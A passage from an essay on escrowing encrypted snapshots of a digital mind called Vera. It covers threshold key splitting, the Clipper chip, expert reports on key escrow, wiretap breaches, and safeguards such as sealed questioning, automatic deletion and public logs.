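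The next table compares this arrangement with simpler ones. It assumes that each holder has a 5 per cent chance of leaking what it holds and a 5 per cent chance of losing it, and that these accidents are independent.

| Arrangement | Chance that the key leaks | Chance that nobody can recover it |
|---|---|---|
| One holder has the key | 5% | 5% |
| Five holders each have the whole key | 23% | Under one in a million |
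| Five pieces, all needed | Under one in a million | 23% |
| Five pieces, any three needed | 0.12% | 0.12% |

The chance that exactly three pieces leak is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or 0.113 per cent, and adding the chance that four or five leak brings the total to 0.12 per cent.

Real accidents are seldom independent. If all five holders run the same software, and there is a 1 per cent chance of a flaw that exposes every machine running it, the chance of a leak rises nearly tenfold, to about 1.1 per cent. Vera should therefore choose holders with different software, suppliers and staff. If three of the holders are in one country, a single judge can also defeat the scheme by ordering them to surrender their pieces, however well they guard against theft.

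A thief can also collect the pieces over several years. If each holder has a 5 per cent chance of a leak each year, each has a 40 per cent chance of at least one leak over ten years, and the chance that three or more of the five leak is 32 per cent. Shamir's remedy is to give the holders new pieces from another random curve with the same value at 0. Old pieces don't combine with new ones, so a thief has to steal three from the same set. If the holders replace their pieces every year and erase the old ones, the ten-year risk falls to about 1.2 per cent.

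### The Clipper chip

Governments have tried something similar with the keys to ordinary communications. In 1993, the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls and other data while letting police with legal authority decrypt them. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls how it worked. Each chip had its own key, which the government split between two agencies. Every encrypted call began with a data field containing that call's key, encrypted with the chip's key. Police who tapped the call could read the chip's serial number from this field, ask the two agencies for their shares of the chip's key, and decrypt the call.

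Each chip did not decrypt a call until it received a valid field from the other end, but its only test of validity was a 16-bit checksum. Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found that about 65,000 tries were enough to produce a field that passed the test but was useless to the police. NIST (1994), the American standards agency, replied that the technology had met its basic objective and stressed that businesses were free not to use it.

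Vera could cheat in the same way by publishing a cryptographic commitment to her real state and giving the archive an encrypted file of nonsense. The agreement should count a file that won't open, or doesn't match the commitment, as a finding against her. She should also publish a commitment to each piece of the key, so that a holder can't make her lose the dispute by handing in a false piece.

Only AT&T ever produced a full product with the chip, a telephone device that cost over $1,000. The government had given up on key escrow by the end of the decade. Blaze thinks the scheme would have failed even without the flaw he found, because the growing database of keys would have been a very attractive target and the chip made encryption expensive just as software was making it almost free.

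### Expert reports and later break-ins

*The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997), by eleven specialists including Blaze, concludes that any system with key escrow is less secure, more expensive and harder to use than the same system without it. Splitting a key in half, for example, at least doubles the cost of keeping it. A key holder may also relax its security over the years, go bankrupt or come under a competitor's control.

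Most of the same group wrote *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) after the head of the FBI and the British prime minister, David Cameron, again called for access to encrypted data. The paper cites real abuses of systems built for lawful wiretaps. In 2004 and 2005, somebody used the wiretapping features of a Greek telephone network to listen to about a hundred senior officials, including the Greek prime minister, for ten months. Insiders at Telecom Italia appear to have enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006. Chinese hackers broke into Google's database of surveillance targets, presumably to learn which of their agents the Americans were watching.

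In November 2024, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, announced further break-ins. Hackers linked to China had entered the networks of several telecommunications companies and copied information subject to court-ordered requests. TechRadar's *FBI says its investigating claims its systems were compromised* reports that the hackers reached systems used for court-authorized wiretaps. According to Fortune (2024), officials thought the hackers' broader aim was wide access to Americans' information.

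In February 2026, the FBI found intruders in a network it uses to manage its own surveillance. Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) reports that the affected system held surveillance data and personal details of people under investigation. *FBI Warns Congress* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the intruders came in through an outside vendor. Reid, Lyngaas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *FBI investigating ‘suspicious’ cyber activities on critical surveillance network* that it was not yet clear whether this breach was connected to the one in 2024. If one vendor served three of Vera's five holders, a breach of that vendor could expose her too.

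These wiretap cases show that hackers and insiders seek out places where an authorized reader can see many people's secrets. The systems didn't store escrowed keys, so the cases are not evidence of how well a careful key holder would perform.

Governments are still seeking access to encrypted data. In 2025, Apple stopped offering its strongest cloud encryption to new users in Britain after the government reportedly ordered it to provide access. The same year, the European Commission published a plan for giving police lawful access to data, including work on encryption.

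### Which lessons apply to Vera

Much of the experts' case concerns demands that only a government would make, as the 1997 report describes them.

| | Government key escrow | Vera's escrow |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Nearly all encrypted messages and files | One snapshot |
| Notice to the owner | None | Before every opening |
| Time allowed for release | Two hours | Weeks |
| How long the key must last | Years | Until the expiry date |

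The extra time is probably the greatest advantage. In 2015, Abelson and colleagues wrote that engineers would normally keep such valuable keys offline or split them among several holders, but that police demands for rapid access made both impractical. Vera's holders could keep their pieces in vaults and spend a week checking a request. Notifying the key's owner also helps, because the owner has the strongest reason to watch for misuse.

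Narrow schemes already work to some extent. Many companies keep spare keys to their employees' laptops. Abelson and colleagues accept that this is tolerable within one well-regulated industry in one country, but they doubt that anyone could extend it to the whole world.

Risk could become concentrated again if escrow became popular. Suppose the same five organizations held pieces for a million minds. Each mind's chance of a leak would still be 0.12 per cent if nothing else changed, but one successful attack would expose them all, so attackers would try much harder. If their efforts raised each holder's risk from 5 to 20 per cent, the chance of a leak would rise to 5.8 per cent, fifty times as high. Minds could limit this concentration by choosing different holders, though most would probably pick the few with the best reputations.

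Key escrow has also tended to spread. The Clipper chip went into telephones, its next version was for email and other data, and by 1997 the proposals covered almost every kind of encryption key. The government called escrow voluntary but used export rules to discourage companies from selling strong encryption without it. Vera's choice could also become voluntary in name only if partners refused to deal with any mind without a snapshot in escrow. Once the snapshot exists, people with other questions will want it. Her employer might ask a court to open it to find out whether she plans to leave, and the privilege against self-incrimination would not stop the holders from complying.

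The last lesson concerns *forward secrecy*, the practice of deleting each key after use so that a thief who breaks in later can't read old messages. Escrow rules this out because someone must keep the key in case it is needed. Vera would lose more than the secrecy of her messages, because several of the protections described earlier depend on forgetting. She could delete her memory of a vote, for instance, but last month's snapshot might still contain it. The snapshot also holds what friends told her in confidence, and they never agreed to the escrow.

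The snapshot may also contain Vera's signing keys. In 1997, Abelson and colleagues found no legitimate reason to keep spare copies of signing keys, which a thief could use to forge contracts and other messages. Vera should therefore keep her signing keys in separate hardware, outside the snapshot.

### When the stolen file is a mind

A stolen wiretap recording reveals only what a person said, but someone who steals a readable snapshot of Vera can run it and ask about things she never said to anyone. If this copy of Vera refuses to answer, the thief can restart her and try another approach as often as necessary, and she won't remember the earlier attempts. The thief can also use the copy to predict what the real Vera will do, at least until the two have diverged.

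The theft could create new victims too. If a thief with both the key and the file would put 10,000 copies to work, a 0.12 per cent chance of theft means an average of about twelve captive minds per promise. Few promises about product designs would justify that risk. The estimate depends heavily on its inputs, but it suggests that Vera should use escrow only for important promises and hold each snapshot only briefly.

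It is less clear whether storing a snapshot could wrong the snapshot itself. A file that nobody runs has no thoughts or feelings, so if moral standing requires experience, storage alone harms nobody. Others might compare the snapshot to an anesthetized patient, who feels nothing but whose plans and attachments still give people reasons to protect her. The two views lead to the same answers on most practical questions while Vera is alive, because she carries on with her life and erasing an old snapshot takes from her only memories she has already lost.

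They differ if Vera dies during the project and the escrowed file is all that remains of her. On the second view, erasing the keys on the expiry date would be close to letting a patient die because her hospital booking had run out. Vera can avoid this by keeping a separate backup for her own survival, under rules that have nothing to do with disputes, although this creates another copy that someone could steal.

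### Questioning in place of release

The adjudicator doesn't need to receive the snapshot. The holders could send their pieces of the key to a machine of the kind used for sealed inspection, which would rebuild the key, ask the snapshot the question, report one answer and erase everything. Abelson and colleagues pointed out in 1997 that splitting a key helps little once someone has put the pieces together, and this arrangement addresses that weakness. The recent attacks on such hardware show that the machine could still leak her mind. But only disputed snapshots would enter it, about one in a hundred in the earlier example, whereas routine inspection would expose every mind to that risk.

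If the adjudicator can settle the question by reading the snapshot, nobody has to run it. But an intention to copy may be detectable only when the mind faces the situation that would activate it, and then the adjudicator would have to run the snapshot. The mind would believe it was still the first day of the project, and it might learn that a later version of itself had been accused of something it had not yet had a chance to do.

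The snapshot's consent would be unusually fresh, since it would remember agreeing to the arrangement moments before, but it still might not want to be erased afterwards. Its interests could also differ from the living Vera's, because she wants the case to end and the snapshot may want to go on living. A fair rule would let the snapshot choose in advance between erasure and a later life as a separate mind, at the expense of whoever loses the dispute. If it chose to live, it would take everything it knows out of the sealed machine, so it would need the same protection as Vera.

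The agreement should also limit the number of questions. An adjudicator who can restart a snapshot a thousand times can keep raising the temptation until some version gives in. The agreement should specify the test situations before the holders release anything, and those situations should resemble what happened in the project. Otherwise an honest mind would have no assurance that the test wasn't designed to make it fail.

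### Deletion and public logs

Automatic deletion works even if two of the five holders cheat. Once any three have erased their pieces, the remaining two are useless, and so is every copy of the encrypted file unless someone breaks the encryption. Vera can't check whether a holder has erased a piece, so she relies on at least three of them being honest.

An early expiry date weakens the threat. Suppose one theft in ten is discovered, with the discoveries spread evenly over three years. If the holders erase their pieces after one year, only a third of those discoveries come in time, and the fine needed to deter theft rises from just over 21 to just over 63. The partner will therefore want a longer escrow than Vera does, but may accept a shorter one if the fine is larger.

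A public log would help prevent secret openings. Each holder would refuse to release its piece until the request had appeared in a record that nobody could alter, where Vera could see it and object. The log could identify snapshots by random numbers, so strangers wouldn't learn who was accused. It would also let the public notice if openings rose from ten a year to ten thousand. The Greek network had no such record, because the company had never bought the wiretapping features and therefore lacked the tools to audit them. The intruders went undetected until some text messages failed to arrive.

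A log can't record a theft by someone who bypasses the procedure. A court might also order the holders to release their pieces and keep the release secret. Vera should place at least three of her five holders in countries whose courts can't give such orders, because the other two couldn't rebuild the key on their own.
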